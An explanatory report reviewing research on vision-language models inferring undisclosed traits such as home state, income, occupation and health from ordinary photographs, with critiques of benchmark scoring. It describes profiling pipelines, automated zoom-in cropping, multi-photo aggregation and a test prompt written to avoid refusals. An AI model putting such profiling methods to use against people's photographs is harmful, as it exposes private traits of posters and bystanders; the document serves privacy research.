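# Inferring occupation, health and other undisclosed traits from ordinary photographs with machine learning

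## What it means to infer a trait from a photograph

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person from data that does not state it. With photographs, the fact might be the person's job, income, home town, health or personality. Software could do this only in narrow cases before vision-language models (VLMs), which are general models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Anyone with access to a VLM can now upload a picture and ask what it suggests about a person.

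*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a dormitory room, the kind a student might post on Reddit under a pseudonym to ask how to arrange the furniture. Nobody in it is identifiable, but an American football team's logo hangs on the wall. GPT4-V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, recognised the logo as that of the Green Bay Packers, who play in Wisconsin, and answered that the occupant was likely from that state.

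The picture showed a Packers logo, and the model had learned the team's home town in training. Inferring that the occupant comes from Wisconsin also requires the generalisation that people tend to support the team they grew up near. This is true often enough to be useful, but it is wrong for Packers fans who grew up in Texas. Tömekçe and colleagues conclude only that the occupant has a high probability of living, or having lived, in Wisconsin. The distinction between living and having lived there matters for a student, whose dormitory can be a long way from home. The home state is an undisclosed trait, a fact that the person has not stated in the photograph or with it.

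### Reading, recognising, recalling and inferring

A model could have arrived at "Wisconsin" by other routes, and they raise different problems.

A model can get a trait right by reading a disclosure in the photograph instead of inferring the trait. If a student card on the desk shows the name of a Wisconsin university, the model only has to transcribe it, and its success depends mostly on how sharp the print is. In *MultiPriv*, a benchmark that covers more than 50 VLMs, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) score this skill, which they call perception, separately from reasoning, which includes deriving one fact about a person from another. Not every test separates the two, and some leave reasoning out. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) points out that an earlier test by Schultenkämper and Bäumer covered only personal details directly visible in the image. A high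 score on such a test is evidence that a model can read those details, but not that it can infer someone's job from a photograph of their living room.

If the occupant had been a famous athlete with his face in view, the model might have recognised him and relied on his identity alone. The dormitory inference did not require naming faces, which is a separate skill that models perform unevenly. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports a small trial of InternVL3.5, a family of openly available VLMs, on photographs of celebrities. The 14-billion-parameter version named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in four pictures out of four. It named Cristiano Ronaldo in one picture out of four, mistook him once for the actor Paul Walker, and twice answered that it could not tell.

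The harm a guess can do depends partly on whether the person in the photograph is identified. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat a medical condition as sensitive information that does not identify anyone by itself but becomes harmful once it is linked to a known person. They give the example of a hospital photograph showing a patient's wristband, a room number and a distinctive treatment device. No single detail identifies the patient, but together they narrow the possibilities to a few people, and the appointment schedule might then reveal which one it is. Sun and colleagues go further and define the risk from a trait as minimal unless the model also links it to the target individual. That seems right for a stranger looking at an anonymous picture, but too lenient for a picture taken from a colleague's account, because the person asking already knows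 whose it is.

The remaining route is recall: the model might have repeated the student's address if the same photograph had been in its training data with a caption giving it. Much of the earlier research on privacy in language models was about this problem, called memorisation. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes memorisation, which can expose only what was in the training data, from inference, which works on anything a user shows the model. In its example, which uses text, a commenter complains of getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. To make sure they were measuring inference, Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the Reddit comments in their test, and found no memorised text beyond a few common web addresses and quotations.

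Inference relies on general facts the model learned in training, such as where the Packers play or where people make hook turns. Keeping someone's photographs out of the training set therefore does almost nothing to prevent inference about that person, although it does protect them against recall.

"Attribute inference" has an older, narrower sense in machine-learning security. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, use it for an attack in which someone holds an incomplete record from a model's training data and queries the model to fill in the missing field. The concern is that the model leaks information about its training data. From here on, this report uses the term for inferring undisclosed traits from a photograph that was not in the model's training data. The idea of inferring hidden traits predates VLMs. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025)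 cites work that used a modified Bayes model to guess hidden traits of social-network users, and other work that guessed people's gender from their film ratings alone.

### Where disclosure shades into inference

A photograph of a pill bottle on a bathroom shelf may disclose a diagnosis or only allow a model to infer one, depending on how much of the label is legible. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues, 2025) lists what such a bottle may show, including a name, an address, a date of birth and even a diagnosis. If the diagnosis is legible, the photograph discloses it and the model only has to read it. If the label shows only the name of the drug, say metformin, the model has to infer the condition. Type 2 diabetes is a fairly safe inference because most people who take metformin have it, though doctors also prescribe the drug for other conditions. If the label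 is too blurred to read, the model can infer only that somebody in the household takes prescription medicine.

The photographer's intention also doesn't determine whether a trait counts as undisclosed. *VizWiz-Priv* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied pictures that blind people had taken with an app to ask remote helpers about their surroundings. Among 1,403 images that showed private content and came with a question, 62 percent of the questions were directly about the private content, such as which pills a bottle held. These people disclosed the content on purpose, but only to one helper and for one reason. Others in the collection didn't know that a letter or a face was in the frame.

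Real answers often mix reading and inferring. In another example from Tömekçe and colleagues, a user shows GPT4-V a kitchen and asks where its owner lives. The model infers the United States from the appliances and returns the coordinates of a box around a sheet of paper that is too small to read. When the user sends back an enlarged crop, the model reads the paper as a Colorado state tax filing and answers "Colorado". A test that scores only the final answer would not distinguish inferring the country from reading the state.

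A rough way to separate them is to imagine all the legible text blacked out. If the answer would survive, it was an inference. Colorado would not survive. Wisconsin would. (The Packers' logo happens to be a capital G, but a G does not spell Wisconsin.)

### How a model gets from an image to an answer

Before VLMs, the usual tool was a trained classifier, a model that sorts images into fixed categories for one task. Its developers first choose the categories, such as "male" and "female", then collect many images and label each with the correct category. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Given a new image, the classifier computes a score for each category and returns the category with the highest score.

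Classifiers of this kind can work well, and a long line of research has trained them to recognise the sex, age and clothing of pedestrians. But a classifier can only choose among the categories it was trained on, and each new trait needs a new collection of labelled images. Building one for income would require many photographs from people whose incomes were known. A pedestrian classifier also wouldn't work on the dormitory photograph, which shows no pedestrians. Tömekçe and colleagues tested only VLMs because they knew of no conventionally trained model that could handle such varied pictures and questions.

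A VLM instead converts the image into a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers that encodes part of the picture, and converts the user's question into tokens of the same kind. A single network, usually a transformer of the type behind chatbots, takes in both sequences and produces a text answer piece by piece. Some developers build a VLM by attaching a ready-made image encoder to an existing language model, while others train on images and text together. Either way, the network can combine the picture with what it learned from an enormous amount of text.

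A VLM needs no training data for the particular trait because it can combine things it has already learned. GPT4-V could connect a photograph of a dormitory to Wisconsin because it had learned to recognise a team's logo and where the team plays. To infer income instead of home state, the user only has to change a sentence in the prompt. Staab and colleagues point out that, for text, someone who wants to profile people no longer has to gather a large dataset and train a model on it, which used to be the expensive part. In a side experiment on attributes from US census data, they found that language models with no special training performed well even compared with classifiers trained for the task.

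This flexibility means that a vision-language model (VLM) will produce an answer about almost any trait, including ones that nobody has tested and ones on which a photograph has no bearing. Its answer to an impossible question can be as fluent as its answer to an easy one. A classifier's makers, by contrast, must at least assemble labelled examples, and can count how often it errs on them. A VLM's general knowledge also includes stereotypes about what different groups of people own and how they live. Asking the model to explain its guess helps only a little, because the explanation is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the guess.

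### Who guesses, and about whom

The photo owner, meaning the person who took, keeps or posted a photograph, may not appear in it. In the dormitory example, the guess is about the occupant and assumes that the occupant posted the picture. Such assumptions are often wrong. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that analysed material on volunteers' own phones. From photographs of a person beside a horse, the app concluded that one volunteer had a personal connection to a horse, perhaps as its owner or a frequent rider. The person was the volunteer's daughter, so the guess was wrong about the volunteer but revealed something true about a relative who had not joined the study. Of all the guesses in the study, which also drew on calendars, contacts and location, about 24 percent were about "the user or someone close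 to them", and 2 percent were about a child. The pill bottle may likewise belong to a husband, a parent or a guest.

*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that the person making the inference is a stranger with no expertise who finds a shared picture and runs it through publicly available tools, with only that image and public information to go on. Companies that handle people's pictures have far more information. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) calls app providers and their partners "semi-trusted" because users hand over images for one purpose, but the company may have a motive to infer sensitive traits from them. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds people who scrape social media in bulk and apps that access a phone's photo album without authorisation, with data brokers as possible customers for the resulting profiles.

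Brokers combine personal data from many sources and sell it. According to Radway and colleagues, buyers use it to target advertisements and to decide who is eligible for public benefits. A buyer might never see the photograph, only a line in a profile that does not identify the trait as a guess. Most of these scenarios are assumptions about who would have a reason to infer traits from photographs, and a test showing that a model can guess a trait does not show that a company is doing so.

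### What counts as a correct guess

Accuracy is the share of a model's guesses that match the ground truth, meaning the labels that the testers treat as correct. What it shows depends heavily on where those labels come from. Liu and colleagues asked 251 volunteers to describe themselves. Tömekçe and colleagues looked at each picture, inferred the traits themselves, and dropped any label that the poster's recent comments contradicted. To study which kinds of private information an image reveals, Tsaprazlis and colleagues had two AI models label 6,736 images and asked people to check 65. A guess that matches a volunteer's own account is probably true, at least for plain facts such as occupation. If the label instead came from somebody who studied the same photograph, a match shows mainly that the model guesses as a careful person would, and the same clue may have misled both.

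The base rate is the share of a population that has a trait. Methods should be compared against it because a program that ignores the picture and always gives the most common answer will be right that often. Published methods do not always do better. When Jayaraman and Evans re-ran older training-data attacks, always giving the most common value did better than three of them in three of four settings.

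A model can also decline to guess. It abstains when it answers "unknown" because the evidence is too thin. In tests by Tömekçe and colleagues, Google's Gemini-Pro often abstained, replying that it could not infer anyone's sex from a picture with no person in it, which many people would consider sensible. A model refuses when it declines to answer because the request breaks its rules. This difference is often lost in scoring. Sun and colleagues, for instance, count refusals as failures along with wrong answers, so a low score may mean that the model cannot make the inference or that its developer has forbidden it.

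Sometimes even a model's full reply doesn't make clear why it gave no answer. *FaceXBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand faces, includes a photograph of the actress Alison Brie with four names to choose from. GPT-4o replied, "I don't know who this person is." It may not have known which name was right, or it may have been following a rule against naming people from their faces. The benchmark marked the reply wrong regardless of the reason.

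## Guessing traits from a single photograph

A VLM that guesses a trait from one photograph usually describes the scene, picks out details that might be relevant, connects them with general knowledge from its training, and then names a trait. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) call this clue-based reasoning in *Doxing via the Lens*. Newer models can also compare several candidate answers and search the web before choosing one, as *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes.

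### From clue to trait

Suppose someone shows a model the dormitory photograph and asks about the occupant's income instead of their home state. The Packers logo no longer helps, so the model has to rely on the room itself. It has to recognise the room as a dormitory, connect dormitories with students, and connect students with small incomes. It then has to choose an income band. Tömekçe and colleagues used five annual bands, the lowest two being no income and $1 to $30,000. A dormitory room gives little sign of whether its occupant has a part-time job, so the model will probably choose the $1 to $30,000 band, though the occupant may have no income.

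Uncertainty compounds along the chain of inferences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 95 percent chance of being right that the room is a dormitory, the same chance of being right that the occupant is a student, and a 60 percent chance of being right to pick "low" over "none". The chance that every step is right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 54 percent. Even a clear clue in a photograph can support only a weak guess, because the chain can't be more reliable than its weakest step.

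Models also make mistakes at the first step, identifying what is in the picture. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* tested three small open models on whether each of 67 private attributes was present in 8,000 photographs. The models marked attributes as present more often than the human labellers did. When the researchers rechecked 50 photographs in which only the models had marked a person's age group as present, the models were right in 64 percent. The figure for gender was 18 percent. Many of the supposed people were statues, drawings or dolls.

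*The Pervasive Blind Spot* tested how closely models' explanations match what drives their guesses, using everyday videos that 58 people in China had published. The researchers had models name the objects they based each guess on, then blurred those objects and had the models guess again. For sex, the explanations matched the effects of blurring well, but for some other traits they matched only weakly. For example, models often cited mobile phones as evidence, although the phones made their guesses less accurate.

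### Enlarging a detail

GPT4-V processed pictures at limited resolution, so it could not always read small details, but it could often identify ones that might matter, as with the Colorado tax form. Tömekçe and colleagues used this ability to automate zooming in. Their program prompted the model for three regions worth enlarging, adjusted each region to cover 16 percent of the image, and sent the crops back in a second request.

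Zooming raised GPT4-V's precise accuracy on where the photo owner lived from 58.4 to 64.9 percent, or five more correct answers out of 77. A precise answer to this question usually named the right city or state. Precise accuracy on where the picture was taken rose by 4.3 points, or four answers out of 92. (The paper's introduction gives the first rise as 59.2 to 65.8 percent, which fits the same five answers out of 76.) The share of homes that the model placed in at least the right country stayed at 87 percent.

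This pattern makes sense if enlarging the photograph mainly helps with letters, emblems and other small print, while the appliances and architecture that suggest a country are visible without it. Some of the gain would then come from reading what is printed in the photograph rather than from inference.

Some newer models can crop and enlarge parts of a picture while reasoning, without an outside program. *What, Whether and How?* (2026) studies four of these "thinking with images" models. A crop in the transcript doesn't prove that the model needed it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) found that one such model, DeepEyes, stated or implied an answer before its first crop on 88 percent of questions. Its final answer matched the early one in 95 percent of those cases. For instance, when asked for the colour of a cart, it answered green and then zoomed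 in. These were general questions about pictures, and crops may matter more when the answer is on a sheet of paper stuck to a fridge.

### The first systematic test

Tömekçe and colleagues built VIP (visual inference-privacy), the first dataset for testing this kind of inference on ordinary posted photographs. They took the images from 48 Reddit forums that seemed likely to have suitable pictures, including ones for desk setups, living rooms, houseplants and cats. They mostly avoided pictures of people, and only 54 of the dataset's 554 labels come from images that show any part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection. *Who Can See Through You?* reports that the dataset has about 280 images, which is an average of about two labels per image.

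For ethical reasons, the researchers labelled the Reddit users' pictures themselves instead of sending them to hired annotators. For each image, a labeller recorded whichever of eight traits they could reliably work out. They had no time limit and could use reverse image search, but not language models. They then checked the poster's last 100 comments and kept only the labels consistent with them. This means they could keep a label even if none of the comments mentioned that trait.

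Each label also has a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. Levels 1 to 3 cover traits the labeller could infer by looking at the photograph, and levels 4 and 5 cover traits that required an online search.

The test asked each of seven models a separate question for each trait. The two commercial models and two of the five open ones got a long prompt that called for step-by-step reasoning and was written to avoid refusals. GPT4-V got the most labels right, at 77.6 percent. The best two open models were CogAgent-VQA, at 66.4 percent, and Idefics 80B, at 65.7 percent. Google's Gemini-Pro scored 60.8 percent, and the other three open models scored between 53 and 60 percent.

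| Trait | Labels | GPT4-V | CogAgent-VQA | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Place of image | 92 | 79.3% | 63.0% | 87.0% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | 67.1% | 56.1% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Place of residence | 77 | 87.0% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Marital status | 26 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 26.9% |

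The results for images showing no part of a person best support the researchers' concern. GPT4-V still got 76.4 percent of the labels right for these images, compared with 88.9 percent for images where part of a person was visible.

GPT4-V's accuracy fell from 85.1 to 78.4 to 72.9 percent over the first three levels of difficulty, as the labels required more reasoning. It then rose to 78.4 and 83.3 percent on the labels for which people had needed a search engine. Nearly all of those labels are about places, and the model had evidently learned enough geography in training to infer them without searching.

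Income was the hardest trait for GPT4-V to infer. The income labels are also the least reliable. People seldom state their salaries in Reddit comments, so many of these labels may only be a researcher's estimate based on the furniture in the photo.

With 554 labels, the 95 percent confidence interval around 77.6 percent runs from 74.1 to 81.1. Three repeat runs with some randomness in the model's output gave 76.2, 77.1 and 77.8 percent, so the result is stable. The interval assumes the labels are independent, but labels from the same image share clues, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

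### Why 77.6 percent is not the chance of a correct guess

VIP scores a model only on traits that a human labeller had already inferred. With about 280 images and eight traits, the dataset could have held roughly 2,240 labels, but it contains 554. The other three-quarters are missing either because a person with unlimited time and a search engine couldn't reach a reliable answer, or because the poster's comments contradicted the labeller's answer. The dataset also excludes images from which labellers could infer nothing.

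Accuracy on all traits of all the photographs would be a weighted average of 77.6 percent on the quarter with labels and some unknown rate on the rest. There is no reason to expect the unknown rate to be near 77.6 percent, though it would be above zero, because random guessing gets sex right half the time and a model may well spot things that the labeller missed.

The scoring was also lenient about location, accepting the country alone when the label named a city. GPT4-V's score on where the picture was taken falls from 79.3 percent to 34.8 percent if only precise answers count. Applying the same rule to both location traits would remove 63 correct answers and lower the overall score to about 66 percent. Whether the stricter rule is fairer depends on what the score is used for. An answer of "United States" is not much of a privacy loss for a Reddit user, because most of the user's readers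 would have assumed it.

Tömekçe and colleagues left out some of the most sensitive traits, such as mental health and race, for ethical reasons. None of the eight scored traits concerns health, so VIP provides no evidence about whether a model can infer an illness from a photograph.

*The Pervasive Blind Spot* comes closer to an unselected sample because it did not select videos for whether someone could infer a trait from them, though it did exclude blurry or static clips and recordings of public events. It tested four models on single frames from the videos and allowed them to answer "unknown". The answers they gave were correct 75 to 88 percent of the time for sex, 47 to 66 percent for age group, 21 to 32 percent for where the person lived, and 13 to 25 percent for income. Random guessing among the six income bands would be correct about 17 percent of the time.

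Even these figures overstate the models' accuracy, because they exclude frames for which a model gave no answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 88 percent on sex but answered for only 14 percent of frames. GPT-4o mini gave an income for about 6 percent of frames and was right on a quarter of those, or under 2 percent of all frames. The paper describes VLMs as "superhuman" at this task, mainly because of results with more than one frame. Its human participants watched whole videos and, except on location, answered every time, while the models could skip hard cases. On income the humans scored 22.8 percent, better than three of the four models working from single frames.

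The gap between this test and VIP has other causes too. For example, the location answers had to include a city and a district, and most of the models were different. But one would expect a large drop when moving from photographs with known clues to whatever people happen to film.

### Cost and speed

Tömekçe and colleagues spent about 40 hours labelling VIP, which comes to $1,400 at their institution's rate of $35 an hour. Running GPT4-V on the whole dataset took five minutes and cost $12. They calculate that the model was about 480 times faster and 117 times cheaper.

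The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans. They had to look for traits in pictures that might contain none, run searches, rate the difficulty and record their certainty. The model only had to answer questions the humans had already found to be answerable. Even if the true ratio were ten times smaller, the model would still be far cheaper.

Posting a picture of one's kitchen used to be fairly safe because hardly anyone would spend nine minutes studying a stranger's kitchen. At the test's prices, analysing a million photographs would cost around $43,000 with the model and $5 million with the labellers. A private detective might always have done this work for one important target, but software makes it affordable for people nobody is particularly interested in. A buyer who only wants a list of likely homeowners can also tolerate many wrong entries.

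### Whether more capable models guess better

Tömekçe and colleagues conclude that models infer traits more accurately as their general capability rises. Their main evidence is that the seven models rank in nearly the same order on VIP as on MMMU, a benchmark of visual understanding and reasoning. If they are right, the privacy risk grows with every new generation of models, even if no one intends it.

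GPT4-V's clear lead fits this, but the rest of the ranking fits less well. CogAgent-VQA and Idefics 80B came second and third, although the researchers describe both as weaker at understanding language than some models that scored lower. Scores also depended heavily on the prompt. CogAgent-VQA scored 66.4 percent with a short prompt and 55.2 percent with the long one, a difference larger than the gap between second and sixth place. The researchers reported each open model's better result, which is reasonable for measuring risk. But seven models are weak evidence of a trend when their order depends partly on the prompt.

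More recent evidence is mostly about location. Jin and colleagues gave four newer models 500 dashcam images from European cities. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2 percent of them within half a kilometre of their true location, and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash placed 41.6 percent. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash placed 15.8 percent. GPT-5.2 placed only 11.4 percent, despite being newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The images come from Cityscapes, a dataset that researchers have shared for about a decade, so some of the success could be recall of training data.

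Luo and colleagues avoided that problem by taking 500 new photographs with iPhones in California. They compared 13 models with 268 people who had little or no experience of working out locations. With one guess, the reasoning models placed an average of 11.6 percent of the photographs within about 560 metres, the distance that counts as "precise geolocation" in California's privacy law. With three guesses, the average rose to 15 percent, and GPT-5 reached 22 percent. The reasoning models were about twice as accurate as the people when Anthropic's Claude models, which often gave no address, were left out. The photographers had deliberately included house numbers and licence plates in some scenes, so the results partly reflect the ability to read text in the images. Accuracy was lower for photographs of homes than for pictures of people in public places.

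There is less evidence about other traits. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their tasks mostly involved recognising and reading private details in plain view. *PriMobiBench* (2026) predicts from tests with phone screenshots that larger models will get better at inferring traits from weak visual signals. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), six models were given invented social-media posts that combined text and images. All of them scored below 6 on income, while the best scored 64.5 on hobbies. Income seems to remain hard to infer even for models much more capable than GPT-4V, probably because photographs and posts usually don't contain enough evidence of it.

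Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, come closest to repeating the original test. Some of their images come from Reddit, and the questions cover location, income, sex and interests. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with three billion parameters that is small enough to run on a good phone, got 48.2 percent right. The images, traits and scoring all differ from VIP's, so this score can't be compared with GPT4-V's 77.6 percent.

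No published test appears to have checked the leading 2025 or 2026 models' guesses about a range of traits from single personal photographs against the truth. Outsiders cannot simply rerun VIP, because Tömekçe and colleagues kept the dataset private to protect the people whose pictures are in it. *Who Can See Through You?* offers a public alternative with 522 images, but avoids the privacy problem by recording no true answers. It measures how often a model answers private questions. Three older models answered between 77 and 94 percent of them, but it is unknown how many of those answers were right.

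## Building a profile from many photographs

The dormitory photograph could not show whether the student still lived in Wisconsin or had only grown up there, but more photographs from the same account might. If a dozen pictures taken over a year show the same few streets in Austin, the student probably lives in Texas, and the Packers logo becomes a clue to where he or she grew up.

### What a collection adds

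A model can't distinguish a habit from a one-off event using a single photograph. *SocialPersona* (2026), a benchmark for inferring people's interests from their social-media posts, instructs the model not to call someone a food enthusiast because of one photo of food. Dates and times can reveal a routine. One picture of a railway platform could come from a day trip, but pictures of the same platform at eight o'clock on several weekday mornings suggest a commute. Differences between settings, such as weekdays and weekends, also help. Someone wearing scrubs in one picture may be at a costume party, but if the scrubs appear on weekdays and never at weekends, they are probably work clothes.

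A collection also lets a model connect a clue in one image with a person in another. *PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an invented album. A screenshot of a reservation contains the name Darius Campbell but no face. Two months later, the album's owner has dinner with a man whom no caption names. The same man appears repeatedly at weekends and family occasions, and one picture shows him with a birthday card addressed to Darius. From these images together, a model can conclude that he is Darius Campbell and probably the owner's partner, which no single photograph would support.

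Software can prepare an album for profiling. *PhotoBench* (2026), a test of photo search on real albums, used face detection to map each owner's social circle and grouped the photographs by time into events.

Yan and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to each list twelve facts about themselves and count the photographs in their albums that supported each fact. For 101 of the 120 facts, the evidence came from more than two photographs, and the median was four. Because there were only ten volunteers and they chose their own facts, the study doesn't show how common such chains are, but they evidently exist in real albums.

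The main test in *PAL-Bench* uses 50 invented albums averaging 733 photographs, of which about 13 percent hold the key evidence. The researchers' system recovered about 61 percent of the facts about the albums' owners. It found 48 percent of the other people in the albums and matched 56 percent of those to the right face, so it correctly identified roughly a quarter of them overall. When the researchers hid all the face data, the system identified nobody but still recovered about 62 percent of the facts about owners. When they hid the text instead, its score on those facts fell by 26.5 points, so much of what it recovered about the owners came from text.

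### The five stages of HolmesEye

Liu and colleagues built HolmesEye to profile people from small sets of photographs. A vision-language model analyzes the pictures, and a language model works from its text output.

In the extraction stage, the language model receives the list of traits and writes advice on what to look for, such as colours, content and composition. The VLM then describes each photograph separately, with that advice in its prompt.

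Next, the VLM compares photographs in groups of three, noting how objects in different pictures relate and where the styles match or differ. The groups are small because models reason worse about many images at once. Liu and colleagues report that groups of three worked better than groups of two, five or seven, but the tables they cite for this show other results.

The language model then sorts all the notes by trait and makes initial guesses. If the evidence for a trait is missing, it writes a follow-up question, such as which scenes could reveal the person's sex. The VLM answers it from the whole set of photographs. Finally, the language model combines the initial guesses with the new answers to assign a value to each trait.

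To test the system, Liu and colleagues recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations. Each volunteer chose ten photographs and supplied the ground truth for twelve traits: age, sex, region, health status, hygiene, daily routine, spending power, income, occupation, social activity, leadership tendency and Myers-Briggs type (one of 16 personality types assigned by a questionnaire). The researchers named the dataset PAPI, for Private Attributes in Personal Images.

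Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 79.7 out of 100 with a single strong prompt and 90.5 when used within HolmesEye. Human participants averaged 75.5 and took about eleven and a half minutes per profile, while HolmesEye took less than three and a half.

The single prompt also included all ten photographs, so the rise from 79.7 to 90.5 measures the benefit of the procedure, not of having a collection. Without the comparison in groups of three, HolmesEye still scored 84.9, and removing other stages lowered its score by four to six points.

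Some of the benefit of using many photographs may come from going over the evidence more than once. In *PriMobiBench*, models built a profile from the same phone screenshots five times, with their earlier answers in view. One small model's share of correct traits rose from 33.7 to 52.3 percent.

The comparison with humans is also flawed. The human participants judged 50 of the 251 sets, but HolmesEye's scores in that comparison match its full-dataset results to the decimal, so the two averages probably cover different people. The abstract describes HolmesEye's 15-point lead over humans as a lead on abstract traits, but it is an average across all twelve traits. With a single prompt, GPT-4o scored 75.9, about the same as the humans.

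### Photographs chosen for their clues

Liu and colleagues told the volunteers to pick photographs that reflected their traits "subtly rather than explicitly". The researchers then checked that the pictures matched the labels, and went back to the volunteer when they did not. Every set therefore contained deliberately chosen clues. Ten random photographs from the same phone would probably include more meals and pets, and fewer clues to the owner's income.

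Some volunteers protected their privacy by supplying similar public images instead of their own photographs. This makes the test easier, though it is hard to measure by how much. A teacher who looks for a public picture resembling her classroom will probably find a typical classroom, without the odd details that might mislead a model. For those sets, the model has to recognise what the volunteer thought would represent the trait. Liu and colleagues also call the 50 people in the human test "simulated individuals", which is hard to reconcile with their description of the volunteers.

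PAPI does have one clear advantage over VIP, the Reddit dataset. Its labels come from the people themselves.

### What a blind guess would earn

HolmesEye's average of 90.5 combines three kinds of score, so it is not the percentage of traits that HolmesEye got right. Only sex required an exact match. Liu and colleagues scored seven traits, including income and health status, by how close the guess came to the true value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the remaining four (age, region, occupation and Myers-Briggs type) from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

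Closeness scoring gives a fairly high score even to a program that ignores the photographs and always gives the middle answer. Liu and colleagues describe their scoring rule only as "relative error", so this calculation is an illustration. Suppose a trait has five levels and a guess loses a quarter of a point for each level it is off. A program that always answers "3" would score as follows.

| True level | Points for answering "3" | People, if evenly spread | People, if clustered in the middle |
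|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 20% | 10% |
| **Average score out of 100** | | **70** | **80** |

The program is exactly right for only 20 or 40 percent of people, yet it scores 70 or 80. A harsher rule would divide the error by the true level and give no credit when the error exceeds that level. The same program would then score 57 or 71.

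Claude with a single prompt averaged 79.1 on the seven traits scored by closeness. That may be no better than a blind guess, depending on the scales and how the volunteers were spread along them. HolmesEye averaged 91.2 on the same traits. Under the rule in the table, that would be an average error of about a third of a level, clearly better than guessing.

HolmesEye with Claude scored 96.8 on leadership tendency, the highest of all twelve traits, which may be too good to be credible. On a five-level scale, that would mean getting about seven people in eight exactly right and missing the eighth by one level. I doubt that most people would rate their own leadership that consistently from one month to the next. Liu and colleagues write that leadership is harder to infer than age or health, but their scores for Claude show the opposite. Running the constant guess on PAPI would have taken almost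 no effort and would have shown how much the photographs contributed.

Claude may have favoured its own answers when grading. The published scores allow a rough check. In HolmesEye, Claude beat Gemini 2.0 Pro by an average of 3.6 points on the four traits that Claude graded and by 1.8 points on the other eight. This is consistent with a slight bias, but the difference is too small to explain much of the result.

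Partial credit matters more for Myers-Briggs types, which have four letters with two possibilities each. If the grader gave a quarter of the credit for each matching letter, random guessing would average 50 out of 100. Claude scored 59.2 with a single prompt and 70.2 inside HolmesEye.

*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the one outside check on the system, testing it on the posts of 50 invented social-media users. The system got 54 percent of the exposed traits at least roughly right, compared with 63 percent for a single agent with search and map tools and 71 percent for Argus, the paper's own system. The people, traits and scoring all differ from PAPI's, so the 54 can't be compared with the 90.5, but the system that dominates on PAPI did worse here than a simpler agent with better tools.

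Peng and colleagues also found that lenient scoring can reward guesswork. When they removed the step in which Argus checks its evidence, its accuracy rose from 71 to 74 percent, but its score on a measure that gives more credit for specific answers and for sensitive traits fell from 0.55 to 0.50. Without the check, Argus made more vague guesses, and enough of them were roughly right to raise its accuracy.

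### How many photographs it takes

Liu and colleagues varied the number of photographs per person for 50 volunteers, using the single prompt. Claude scored 62.2 with five photographs, 72.5 with seven, 76.2 with nine, 79.7 with ten and 80.1 with eleven. The other three models also improved a lot up to ten photographs but hardly at all with the eleventh. Liu and colleagues took this as support for using ten per person.

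The curve probably reflects PAPI more than photo albums in general. A volunteer who has to cover twelve traits with ten pictures may include only one clue to some of them, and removing half the pictures removes many of those clues. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to missing data. The calculation above supports this, since 62.2 is below what a constant middle guess might earn on most of the traits. With five photographs, Claude probably left traits blank more often than it guessed them badly.

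The scores for ten photographs are also suspicious because, for all four models, they match the averages for the full set of 251 people to the decimal. A sample of 50 would be very unlikely to match them by chance. If the ten-photograph scores come from all 251 people and the rest from the 50 volunteers, the change of people may explain part of the rise at ten photographs and part of the levelling off at eleven.

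Most photographs in a real album would be useless for inferring any given trait. If about 13 percent held useful evidence, as in the invented albums of Yan and colleagues, someone would have to search nearly 80 photographs to find ten useful ones. The choice of images matters as well as the number. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, models guessed more accurately from video frames selected for the objects in them than from frames selected at random.

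### Tests on invented people

Few people will give researchers their whole photo album along with their income and medical history, and publishing such a dataset would be a serious breach of privacy. Researchers therefore create fictional people. In PRISM, the dataset used in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, a program assigns twelve traits to each of more than 500 fictional people, using population statistics to keep the combinations plausible. For example, income depends on occupation, and hobbies depend on age. Language models then write events and posts for each person, and an image generator illustrates them.

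The researchers gave six models the text alone, and then the text with the images. Adding images raised the average score for sex from 18.5 to 92.9 and for age from 7.2 to 44.0, but lowered the average for hobbies from 70.2 to 61.6. The text-only score for sex was worse than random guessing, presumably because the models often gave no answer.

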